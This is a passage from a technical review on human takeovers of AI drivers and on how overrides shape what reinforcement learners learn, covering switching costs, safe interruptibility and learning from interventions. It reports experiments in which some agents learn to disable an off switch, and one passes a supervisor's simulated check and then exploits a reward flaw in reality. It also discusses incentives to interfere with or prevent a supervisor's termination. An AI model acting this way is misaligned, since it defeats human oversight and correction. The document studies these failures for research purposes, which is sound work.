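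Even if every handover succeeds, frequent changes of driver are tiring. A planner that compares two drivers at every step may keep switching because one is slightly better on this block and the other on the next. Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, discourage this by charging for each switch. A switching policy picks a driver d_t, human or machine, at each of L steps, and the aim is to minimize the expected value of:

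Σ [c_e(s_t, a_t) + c_c(d_t) + c_x(d_t, d_{t−1})]

The environment cost c_e depends on the state and the action, and covers events such as hitting an obstacle. The control cost c_c applies to each step that a given driver is in control, and a designer can get more automation by raising it for the human. The switching cost c_x depends on the current and previous drivers, so the planner has to include the previous driver in its state, much as the competence-aware system includes the previous level.

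Suppose a car has to drive ten blocks, of which blocks 3, 5 and 7 are crowded. The machine's driving costs 1 on a clear block and 9 on a crowded one. The human's driving costs 1 on any block, plus a control cost of 2. The machine has control at the start, and each switch costs x. These are the total costs of four plans:

| Blocks the human drives | Switches | x = 0 | x = 3 | x = 7 | x = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
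| 3, 5 and 7 | 6 | 16 | 34 | 58 | 70 |
| 3 to 7 | 2 | 20 | 26 | 34 | 38 |
| 3 to 10 | 1 | 26 | 29 | 33 | 35 |
| None | 0 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |

If switching carries no penalty, the human drives only the crowded blocks. Once the penalty per switch exceeds 1, the human should drive from block 3 through block 7. Driving the two clear blocks in between adds 4 to the total penalty but avoids four switches. Once the penalty per switch exceeds 6, the human should drive to the end instead of handing back control.

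When the switching penalty is above 8, the machine drives the whole way, including the crowded blocks where it is much worse. A designer who sets a high penalty to spare the human could therefore make the trip more dangerous.

### Learning whom to trust with the wheel

The example assumes that the planner knows how both drivers behave. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (2020), an earlier version of the same work, covers switching when the human's policy is known and learning to switch when it isn't. In the published version, Balazadeh and colleagues allow the policies of all the drivers and the behavior of the environment to be unknown.

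They represent each step as a two-layer MDP. In the first layer, the switching policy picks a driver, who takes action a with probability p_d(a | s). In the second, the environment moves to the next state with probability p(s′ | s, a). The system estimates the two layers separately, whereas an ordinary learning algorithm would estimate only the combined result of giving a driver control. The system can therefore reuse what it learns about the road when a new driver gets in, since braking on ice has the same effect whoever brakes.

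Their algorithm, UCRL2-MC, adapts a standard reinforcement learning method called UCRL2. It repeats these steps over a series of episodes:

1. It counts which actions each driver has taken in each state and where those actions led.
2. It builds a confidence set around each estimated distribution. These sets contain every distribution that is still plausible, and they shrink as the counts grow.
3. It finds the switching policy with the lowest expected cost under the most favorable distributions in the sets.
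4. It follows that policy for one episode and updates the counts.

The third step works backward from the end of the episode. If v_t(s, d) is the lowest plausible cost from step t onward when d was the previous driver, then:

v_t(s, d) = min over d′ of {c_c(d′) + c_x(d′, d) + min over p_d′ of Σ p_d′(a | s) [c_e(s, a) + min over p of Σ p(s′ | s, a) v_{t+1}(s′, d′)]}

The outer minimum picks the next driver, and the two inner ones make the algorithm optimistic about that driver and about the road. For example, suppose the human's cost on some block is between 2.5 and 3.5, and the machine's is between 2 and 8. The machine gets control because its cost could be as low as 2. If its cost is that low, the system has found the better driver. Otherwise, the new data raise the lower end of the machine's range, and the human eventually gets control back.

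Balazadeh and colleagues measure the price of this learning as regret, which is the extra expected cost compared with always using the best switching policy. After T steps in total, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most on the order of:

L√(|A||S||D|T) + L|S|√(|A|T)

This bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, including the dependence on δ. |S|, |A| and |D| are the numbers of states, actions and drivers. The first term covers learning how the drivers behave, and the second covers learning how the environment responds. Both grow with the square root of T, so the regret is sublinear. If the number of steps rises 100-fold, the bound on total regret rises about tenfold, and the bound on average regret per step falls to about a tenth.

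The proved advantage over UCRL2 applies when several teams work in similar environments and share what they learn about those environments. For 25 cars in one city, the environment's part of the total bound is about 5 times as large as for one car if the cars pool their data, and 25 times as large if they don't. The cars still have to learn about each human driver separately.

Balazadeh and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation, on a standard problem called RiverSwim and on an obstacle-avoidance task with several teams, each made up of one human and one machine driver. The algorithm did better than ones that ignored the two-layer structure. These results support pooling data, but because the drivers were simulated, they don't show whether real people drive as the model assumes.

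The confidence sets are also very wide. Suppose there are 100 states, 3 actions and 2 drivers, and the system has completed 10,000 episodes of 10 steps with δ = 0.05. Even after 1,000 observations of one driver in a particular state, the confidence set includes action probabilities that differ from the observed share by about 0.21. A system that followed the theory exactly would need far more data than most drivers could provide.

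Optimism is a risky way to collect that data on a real road, since the algorithm can give control to a driver because it has little data on them. Unlike gated exploration, it doesn't need the supervisor's agreement first. An algorithm can have low regret and still make serious mistakes, which could include a crash, as long as they become rare enough.

The model also assumes that switches are immediate and always succeed. Each driver's behavior depends only on the current state, so a human who took the wheel a second ago drives the same as one who has been driving for an hour. The switching cost penalizes the change but doesn't make the driving worse afterwards. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a practical version may need to model the different reaction times of people and machines.

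*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) models the driver in the first moments after a takeover as an agent in a partially observable MDP, with noisy perception, delayed actions and an aversion to looming hazards. A switching model could include this driver model if its state also recorded the time since the last handover.

### Who starts a handover

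In each of these models, software normally starts the handover, but the person's options differ:

| Model | What starts a handover | If the person doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Electric Elves | The assistant's policy | The assistant waits, delays the meeting or decides |
| Wray and colleagues' car | The route plan | The car sends another message or pulls over |
| Balazadeh and colleagues' two-layer MDP | The switching policy | The model has no such case |

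Friday's users had the most influence, since they could request a delay themselves and require Friday to ask them in situations they chose. In Wray and colleagues' transition function, control changes only when the plan calls for it, so the probability that a driver grabs the wheel unasked is zero. Balazadeh and colleagues give neither driver a way to refuse or demand control, although they note that letting a human operator switch may sometimes help.

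Real supervisors step in unasked, and a dissatisfied observer may end the run. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) models a driver who decides when to take over and a car that chooses only the route. The car's planner predicts takeovers and accounts for them when it compares routes.

The main example assumes that the car can always handle incidents safely but that the driver doesn't know this. A takeover therefore never prevents an accident, and a route with fewer takeovers is no less safe. If the car sometimes made dangerous mistakes, a planner that preferred such routes could avoid the streets where the driver would have been right to step in.

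## How overrides affect what a reinforcement learner learns

Overrides change the rewards a learning agent receives, so the agent can learn to avoid places where its supervisor steps in, even if it has no model of the supervisor. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it back in. The robot earns nothing for those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though carrying boxes in is still the more important job.

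Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two versions of the same algorithm that differ in only one term can respond to overrides in opposite ways.

### The modified-action MDP

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study overrides with a modified-action MDP. This is an ordinary MDP with an added function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, the agent always carries out the action its policy picks, so P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s). A supervisor can make the two differ. For example, if a car's policy is always to pull out around a parked truck, but the supervisor makes it pull over instead 80% of the time, then π gives pulling out a probability of 1 and P_A gives it 0.2.

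P_A can depend on the whole policy as well as the current choice. For example, a supervisor might check what the policy would do in another situation before letting the agent continue. The definition also covers unintended changes, such as when a damaged motor no longer responds reliably.

The competence-aware system instead includes overrides in the transition probabilities and plans for them as a predicted cost. In a modified-action MDP, the transition probabilities describe only the world, and the override changes which action takes effect.

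### The update rules

Suppose that the agent is in state S, action A is carried out, and the agent receives reward R and arrives in state S′. Q-learning then adjusts its estimate for that action:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ max over a′ of Q(S′, a′) − Q(S, A)]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ is the discount factor. Because of the maximum, Q-learning values the next state as if the agent will take the best action there.

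Sarsa, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses a particular next action A′ instead of the maximum:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

In an ordinary MDP, A′ is the agent's next action. With overrides, A′ could mean either the action the policy picks or the action that is executed. Langlois and Everitt call the version that draws A′ from the policy Virtual Sarsa, and the version that uses the executed action Empirical Sarsa. In all of these rules, A is the executed action, so the learner has to know what the supervisor made it do.

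### A car that keeps getting stopped

A car at a junction can take a side street for a reward of 4, or take the main street, where a truck is parked. Behind the truck, it can pass for a reward of 10, wait for 5, or pull over for 0, and then the trip ends. The supervisor overrides 80% of attempts to pass by making the car pull over. Rewards are not discounted, and turning onto the main street gives no reward itself.

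All three rules learn the same values behind the truck: 10 for passing, 5 for waiting and 0 for pulling over. An override doesn't lower the value of passing, because the learner records the result under "pull over", the action that was carried out. The rules differ in how they update the value of taking the main street at the junction. Suppose the car takes the main street, its policy picks "pass", and the supervisor overrides. Q-learning updates the main street toward the maximum, 10. Virtual Sarsa updates it toward the value of the action the policy picked, also 10. Empirical Sarsa updates it toward the value of pulling over, 0. Since 20% of attempts to pass go ahead, Empirical Sarsa's estimate settles at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.

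A method that does not use Q-values but searches for the policy with the highest total reward learns to wait behind the truck instead. Waiting gives a total reward of 5, compared with 4 for taking the side street and 2 for trying to pass.

| Learning method | Estimated value of the main street | What the car does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa | 10 | Takes the main street, tries to pass | 2 |
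| Empirical Sarsa | 2 | Takes the side street | 4 |
| Direct search for reward | 5 | Takes the main street, waits | 5 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa lead to the same choices whether the supervisor overrides 0%, 50% or 99% of attempts. Empirical Sarsa switches to the side street when the supervisor overrides more than 60% of attempts, and direct search switches to waiting above 50%.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives. Empirical Sarsa has an incentive to steer toward states with fewer harmful overrides. Once it is behind the truck, though, it still tries to pass, because it accounts for overrides only in future steps. Direct search also has an incentive to change the choice that triggers the override. They call both incentives adversarial, although the results in this example are harmless and waiting may be what the supervisor wants. But the same calculation favors any action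 that reduces overrides, including actions that interfere with the supervisor.

### What the rules converge to

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal Q-values of the MDP without overrides, if the agent carries out every action in every state infinitely often. The main step is short. Q-learning settles on values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

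P_A doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is the same whatever the supervisor does. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its policy also becomes greedy over time, meaning it increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate.

The exploration condition applies to executed actions, so a strict supervisor can prevent it from being met. If the supervisor overrides every attempt to pass, the car never updates its initial estimate of what passing is worth. Taking occasional random actions, the usual remedy, doesn't help if the supervisor blocks those too.

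Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and they may not. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, an agent has three actions. The first ends the task with a reward of 2, and the second ends it with −2. The third gives 1 and lets the agent choose again, with a discount factor of 0.9. The supervisor replaces the third action with the second, but only if the policy picks the third with certainty. If the policy picks the third action with a probability α below 1, its value is 2 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.9α). This is always more than 2, so the policy should pick it with certainty. But then the supervisor steps in, the value falls to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and the first action is better. No policy is consistent with its own values. (The printed proof gives a different formula for the value and names the wrong best action at the end, but the conclusion is correct.)

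### Tests in small simulated tasks

Langlois and Everitt compared the three rules with an evolution strategy, which searches directly for policies with high total reward. In their main task, the agent can choose to work in a simulation or in reality, and in both it can exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 and 1. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets a reward of −3. In 10% of cases, the agent ends up in the environment it didn't choose.

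Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to choose reality and try to exploit the flaw, and were repeatedly caught. With these rewards, their policy earns 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 on average. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose the simulation, which earns 0.6. Working in reality without exploiting the flaw would have earned 1.8. The evolution strategy needed far more training but found the policy with the highest reward, 2.7, which passed the supervisor's check and still exploited the flaw in reality. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs.

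Langlois and Everitt argue that the worst-scoring agents may be the best to have, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. This is a good argument if someone reads the scores and fixes the reward. If the supervisor only aborts the task each time, the agent will keep trying.

The other two tasks show the drawback of indifference more directly. In one, the agent may be stopped on its way to a goal unless it first disables an off switch. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents left the switch alone, while the Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategy agents learned to disable it. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the agent's path gives a small reward, but afterwards 90% of the agent's actions are replaced at random. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. A learning rule that ignores changes to the agent's actions does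 so whether the changes come from a supervisor's override or from damage to the agent.

Leike and colleagues, who designed the original versions of these two tasks, suspected that the difference was between on-policy methods such as Sarsa, which learn about the policy they are following, and off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which can learn about a different policy. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and matches Q-learning, so that explanation fails. In an additional test, REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, behaved differently from all the others, and Langlois and Everitt left the reason for later work.

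In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) corrected the causal diagram that Langlois and Everitt used to identify incentives, which could be read as letting the agent see the override before making its decision. The correction doesn't affect the convergence theorems, because their proofs use the update equations, not the diagram. Kenton and colleagues also warn that incentives inferred from such diagrams are reliable only if nothing except the agent's own decision rules adapts to the rest of the system. A supervisor who overrides less as their trust grows would break this condition.

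### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong had asked a narrower question five years earlier: can a person repeatedly interrupt an agent while it is learning, without changing what it learns? In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy π with an interruption policy π_INT, such as "stop" or "back away from the cliff". The agent then follows:

INT(π)(a | s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

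I(s) indicates whether someone or something calls for an interruption in state s, and θ is the probability that the call takes effect. This probability is part of the agent's design and rises toward 1 during training.

An agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, some such schedule for θ lets it learn to act as well as an optimal agent that will never be interrupted again. The strong form of the definition requires the gap in value between the two agents to shrink to zero, while the weak form requires this only of the gap's average over time.

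Q-learning meets the strong form, but ordinary Sarsa doesn't meet even the weak one. The proof for Sarsa uses two states and a discount factor of 0.5. The first policy earns 1 per step, for a total value of 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, but passes through a state where interruptions reduce the reward to 0. The second avoids that state and earns 0.9 per step, for a value of 1.8. If at least half the calls to interrupt take effect, the first policy is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. Sarsa includes the interruptions in its estimates, so it learns the second policy, and its value stays 0.2 below the optimum however long it trains. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing A′ from the agent's own policy, the same change that defines Virtual Sarsa.

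These guarantees require the agent to explore despite the interruptions, so θ can't be 1 from the start. One schedule that works is to explore with probability c/√n and set θ = 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, one call in ten has no effect after 100 visits, and one in a hundred after 10,000. The stop button is therefore least reliable early in training, when the agent is least competent.

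A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. In a state with three actions where someone always calls for an interruption, the bound in the proof guarantees each action a probability of at least cc′/(3n) on visit n. With both constants at 1, this adds up to about three expected tries per action in 10,000 visits. Reducing c′ to 0.01 limits failed calls to at most 1%, but it also lowers the guaranteed number of tries to about 0.03. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee. For a robot near a cliff, a designer would probably give up the guarantee to keep the button reliable.

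Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealized agent, too powerful for any real computer to run, can meet the weak form in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. So a sufficiently capable reward-seeking agent doesn't have to resist interruption. The proof doesn't show that the systems people build will have this property, and Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that search directly for policies could easily be given it. One such method, Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy, lacked the property and learned to disable the off switch.

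### What indifference costs

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already specified the correct reward. If so, an override contains no information the agent needs, and the agent should ignore it when learning. The warehouse robot should keep valuing trips outside, because rain doesn't affect how useful the boxes are.

The car at the junction is a harder case. If the supervisor stops it from passing because there is a school nearby, and the reward doesn't account for schools, the overrides are the only evidence of the mistake. Q-learning discards that evidence. The car tries to pass on every trip, the supervisor has to stop it 80% of the time, and on the first day without a supervisor it passes every truck. Indifference to overrides removes the agent's reason to avoid correction, but it also prevents the agent from learning from correction. An indifferent agent also has no reason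 to keep the override working if doing so takes any effort.

A designer can choose a different balance by changing what the learner records. If the car stores the action it proposed instead of the one it carried out, it attributes the result of each override to "pass". The value of passing falls to 2, so Q-learning chooses the main street and waits, for a reward of 5. The same change would teach Q-learning to avoid the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can therefore get the desired behavior in both of their tasks by recording executed actions where the agent should ignore a change and proposed actions where it should learn from one. This works only if the change depends on what the policy does in the current state, and the designer has to decide in advance which changes the agent should ignore and which it should learn from.

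Researchers face the same choice with safety filters, programs that automatically replace an unsafe action with a safe one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare treating the filter as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy, and prove that the best achievable value is the same. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained with every action filtered can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. Filtering during training therefore doesn't have to reduce final performance, as long as the filter stays on.

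A safety filter can make learning harder. If a filter limits a car to 30 miles an hour, proposals of 35 and 60 both become 30 and earn the same reward, so the reward does not move the learner from 60 toward 35. Markgraf and colleagues prove that this loss of information occurs whenever a filter maps several unsafe actions to the same safe one. If someone later removes the filter, the car may drive at 60. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes this kind of dependence, in which an agent performs badly without its filter.

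The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, often its square. If the filter corrects proposals to a limit of 30, a proposal of 35 gets a penalty of 25 and one of 60 gets a penalty of 900, which gives the learner a direction to improve in. The penalty also trains the learner to avoid corrections. With a fixed filter that the agent can't influence, the only way to do that is to propose safer actions. But a human supervisor also overrides less when inattentive, and a penalty for each override falls equally whether the agent proposed safer actions or the supervisor stopped paying attention.

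Another option is to keep the corrections out of the agent's reward and use them as training data, so that the agent learns from what the supervisor did after taking over.

### Supervisors whose patience runs out

In most of these examples, the supervisor reacts to the current state and action. A passenger may instead tolerate one harsh brake and end the ride after the fifth. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an observer of this kind. Each action has a cost c that the agent can't see, and the probability that the observer ends the episode at a given step is:

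ρ(C − b) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − C))

C is the total cost so far, including the cost of the current action, and b sets how patient the observer is. After termination, the agent earns nothing more. Good behavior can have a negative cost, which offsets the cost of earlier mistakes.

Suppose that b = 4, each harsh brake costs 1, and the agent earns 1 per step. If it makes no further mistakes, it can expect the following:

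| Harsh brakes so far | Chance of termination at each step | Expected reward before termination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 55.6 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 21.1 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 8.4 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 |

The problem is an MDP only if the state includes C. The Q-values then satisfy:

Q(s, a, C) = r(s, a) + (1 − ρ(C − b)) E[Q(s′, a′, C + c(s′, a′))]

The probability that the agent is not terminated at each step acts as a discount factor. This probability falls as costs build up, so an agent close to termination gives less weight to later rewards.

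The agent has to learn the costs only from whether the observer ends the episode, but this gives it some information at every step, since a step without a termination suggests that the total cost is still low. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated cost of an action shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. Their algorithm's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. This bound on regret is very loose for long tasks, since doubling the length of an episode makes the bound about 19 times larger. The costs are also hard to learn if the observer ends nearly every episode at once or almost never ends one.

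For larger problems, Tennenholtz and colleagues estimate the costs with neural networks. They tested this on a simulated five-lane road, where the car earned rewards for overtaking and a simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. Their method scored 8.7 on average, compared with 5.3 for a standard method that ignored terminations and 5.9 for one that applied a fixed penalty to each termination. This is a 47% improvement over the best standard method, although they describe it as double.

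They then asked five people to watch recorded driving and stop it in situations of "continual discomfort", and used the resulting 512 examples to train a simulated passenger. With this passenger, the basic version of their method earned 8.3 and the best version 11.8, compared with 7.4 for the fixed penalty. The people never rode with the learning agent, so the test doesn't show how they would have reacted as its driving changed.

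Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximizing reward are aligned, because an agent that survives longer collects more reward. This is true in their model, where the agent can lower the chance of termination only by doing things the observer dislikes less. However, this objective also gives the agent the incentive to avoid interruption that Orseau and Armstrong set out to remove. Learning the passenger's preferences from terminations is useful when terminations result only from the passenger's discomfort. If the agent could also prevent the passenger from ending the ride, the same objective would reward it for doing so.

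### Explaining a fixed agent to the person who may take over

An agent that has stopped learning can't adapt to overrides. Writing about agency, Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that the training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but the finished policy usually doesn't. The person overriding the agent can still learn. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) propose showing people how the agent behaves so that they time their takeovers better.

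In this version of the model, the agent's policy and the person's policy are both fixed. At any step, the person can take over for h steps, with a penalty of c, before the agent resumes. If c is 3, a takeover is worthwhile when it raises the expected total reward by more than 3, counting both the h steps and the effect of the state in which the agent resumes. A person who can't predict the agent will take over too often or fail to take over when it matters.

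Menkes and colleagues select a few recordings of the agent for the person to watch beforehand. They propose three ways to score a selection. The first two train networks on the selected recordings. One measures how uncertain the resulting value estimates are, and the other measures how far they are from estimates based on all the data. The third measures how well a program trained only on the selection predicts the agent's actions in new situations. They search for high-scoring selections with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines good candidates.

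A study with 160 participants tested the prediction score using a simulated highway car that drove well in three lanes but only accelerated or only slowed down in the leftmost one. Participants watched five recordings and then chose in which of two paused scenes they would take over. Those who had seen a high-scoring set of recordings did better than those who had seen a low-scoring set (p = 0.02).

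Every participant in the study saw recordings, so it shows that the choice of recordings matters but not how much watching them helps. Participants only said when they would take over and never drove the car. In an earlier pilot, people who saw a collision in the recordings tended to link the agent with other scenes containing collisions, regardless of the agent's speed or lane changes. A set of recordings informative for a prediction program can therefore still mislead a person about where the agent needs help.

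## Training driving agents from human takeovers

A takeover gives a learning agent more information than a penalty does, because the supervisor both rejects what the agent was about to do and demonstrates an alternative. Some researchers train driving agents from takeovers alone, with no reward function, so the results depend heavily on how well the supervisor watches and drives.

### Proxy value propagation

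Peng, Mo and colleagues presented proxy value propagation in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2023). The agent drives while a supervisor watches and can take control by holding down a button. During a takeover, only the supervisor's action a_h reaches the car, but the software also records a_n, the action the agent would have chosen in the same state.

The agent learns a Q-value for each action, called a proxy value because it doesn't estimate any real reward. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

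J_PV = average of [Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_n) + 1]²

J_TD = average of [Q(s, a) − γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]²

The first loss uses only takeovers. It pushes the value of the supervisor's action toward +1 and the value of the agent's rejected action toward −1. The second, the temporal-difference loss, is the Q-learning update without a reward. It uses all the driving data, whoever was in control, so the +1 and −1 labels spread to states where nobody intervened. The agent picks the action with the highest value.

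A simpler idea is to give a reward of +1 for the supervisor's actions and −1 for the agent's rejected ones. But the car never carries out a rejected action, so there is no record of the state that would have followed. An ordinary update needs that state, so only the +1 rewards can be used. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the agent learned nothing useful, because it could collect the reward by driving badly enough to make the supervisor take over.

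### A worked example in three steps

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and a car meets a parked truck:

1. The car turns onto the street, and nobody intervenes.
2. It drives up to the truck, and nobody intervenes.
3. It starts to pull out while a van is coming, so the supervisor takes over and brakes.

| Step | Action | Proxy value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Brake (supervisor) | 1 | Label |
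| 3 | Pull out (agent) | −1 | Label |
| 2 | Drive up to the truck | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 |
| 1 | Turn onto the street | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 |

The table leaves out that braking also appears in the temporal-difference loss, because the car did brake. If the states after braking are worth 0 and the two losses have equal weight, the value of braking settles halfway, at 0.5. The earlier values then fall to 0.45 and 0.405, but the ranking stays the same.

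The −1 doesn't spread backward, because the update uses the best action in the next state, which is now braking. As with the learning rules that ignore overrides, the car gets no reason to avoid the street. It may even prefer that street to a side street where nobody has ever taken over, which has a value of 0 in this example. Proxy values therefore reflect how soon the car will reach a situation that the supervisor has demonstrated, rather than how well it drives.

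### Driving with five participants

Peng and colleagues tested the method with human supervisors rather than a program simulating them. The supervisors were five college students who had driver's licenses and had played video games. They practiced until they had completed at least ten successful runs. The tasks were driving in two research simulators (MetaDrive and CARLA) and in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and navigating rooms in a grid world.

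These are the results for MetaDrive with a keyboard. After training, each agent drove alone on new maps:

| Method | Steps driven by a person | Crashes in training | Successful test trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value propagation | 14,600 of 40,000 | 77 | 86% |
| HACO | 19,200 of 40,000 | 130 | 14% |
| Intervention weighted regression | 35,800 of 45,000 | 52 | 47% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 of 51,000 | 56 | 5% |
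| TD3 | 0 of 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% |
| SAC | 0 of 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% |

HACO is an earlier method that also learns values from takeovers. HG-DAgger and intervention weighted regression imitate the supervisor. TD3 and SAC are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from a reward.

Human supervision greatly reduced crashes during training. But proxy value propagation had more crashes than the two imitation methods, in which people drove more than three quarters of the time. Its trained agent averaged 0.90 crashes per test trip, more than TD3 (0.47), SAC (0.73) or a human driver (0.39). The agents' scores are somewhat optimistic because Peng and colleagues report the best version of each agent saved during training.

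Without the temporal-difference loss, which spreads the labels, the success rate fell from 86% to 22%. Results also depended on the control device. With a gamepad, people drove only 19% of the steps and the agent succeeded on 92% of test trips. In CARLA, the agent completed 73% of its trips after 24,000 steps, compared with 60% for intervention weighted regression. In Grand Theft Auto V, training took 16 minutes and 1,200 steps of human driving.

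The participants also rated four of the methods from 1 to 5. Proxy value propagation scored 4.8 for doing what the participants intended, and intervention weighted regression came second with 4.0. On stress, where a higher score means more relaxed, the two were nearly equal at 4.7 and 4.5, while HACO scored 2.3. Peng and colleagues had removed the random variation from their agent's actions because participants found jittery driving tiring to supervise.

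Later work has reduced the amount of human driving. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows the supervisor where the car is heading over the next second, so that the supervisor can take over before the car gets into a dangerous situation. The software also applies each correction to the next few predicted states. With human supervisors in MetaDrive, the agent reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them driven by a person. Proxy value propagation reached 46% with 4,900 human-driven steps.

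In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended proxy value propagation and trained a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University. The driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps, then became rarer. They jumped at about 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, before falling again by 60,000. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete its route without help.

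### When the supervisor is wrong

Peng and colleagues assume that the supervisor always acts well and stays attentive, and they acknowledge that poor human driving would damage learning. Real supervisors get tired, misjudge situations and struggle with unfamiliar controls.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured how good takeovers are. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The researchers scored the people's actions against those of a well-trained reference agent. In 83% of takeovers, the person made slower progress than the reference agent would have, and in 30% the robot ended up further from its goal.

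When people corrected a robot arm, their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. In the rest, proxy value propagation would have labeled the better action as bad, or rated one of two equally good actions above the other. This is a serious problem for any method that treats every takeover as a correct demonstration, although drivers may do better with a steering wheel than these participants did with a robot arm.

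People also tended to take over after progress had stalled for a while, not in response to one bad action. The action the software records at the moment of takeover may therefore not be the one that caused it.

### A second agent that decides when to ask

In 2025, Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, proposed relying on people's judgments more than on their driving. They argue that it is easier to say which of two stretches of driving was better than to drive perfectly. Their system has a learning agent, which drives, and a gating agent, which decides when a person should take over:

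1. The gating agent estimates the long-term value of leaving the learning agent in control and of giving control to the person. If the person's value is higher, it requests a takeover.
2. The person drives for a fixed number of steps, four in the main experiments.
3. The person says whether the request was justified, and whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one.
4. The software uses these answers to train the gating agent.

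A reward model r_ψ turns the comparisons into numbers. If R and R′ are the total rewards that the model assigns to two stretches, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability exp(R) / (exp(R) + exp(R′)). With totals of 2 and 1, this is 73%. Training adjusts r_ψ until such predictions fit the person's answers. The gating agent's own reward adds the person's verdict on the request, I(s), to the modeled reward for the driving that follows:

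r_g = I(s) + λ Σ r_ψ(s, a)

The learning agent gets a reward of −1 for its last action before each takeover and 0 for its other actions. It doesn't copy the person at all, so it doesn't learn clumsy driving from them.

This penalty spreads backward to earlier actions, unlike in proxy value propagation. If every way of passing the truck leads to a takeover, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, pulling out has a value of −1, driving up to the truck −0.9 and turning onto the street −0.81. The car learns to take the side street instead. This incentive to avoid requests for help is useful only if the gating agent makes those requests at the right times.

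The person judges the gating agent only when it makes a request. If the agent misses a danger, nobody marks the mistake, so the agent has to learn about it indirectly through the reward model.

### The guarantee

Xue and colleagues prove that during training, the person and the learning agent together do almost as well as the better of the two would alone. If η is the expected total reward, π_b the combined policy, π_h the person's and π_l the learning agent's, then:

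η(π_b) ≥ max{η(π_h), η(π_l)} − 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest error in the reward model for any state and action. An error of ε at each step changes the estimated value of either choice by at most ε / (1 − γ). When the gating agent compares two such values, a wrong choice therefore loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ). Adding up these losses over the discounted future multiplies them by 1 / (1 − γ), which gives the bound. ∎

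The bound is weak in practice. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, the subtracted term is 20,000ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the reward model's error ε is below 0.005 everywhere. The bound also covers a gating agent trained only on the reward model, but the actual agent also learns from the person's verdicts.

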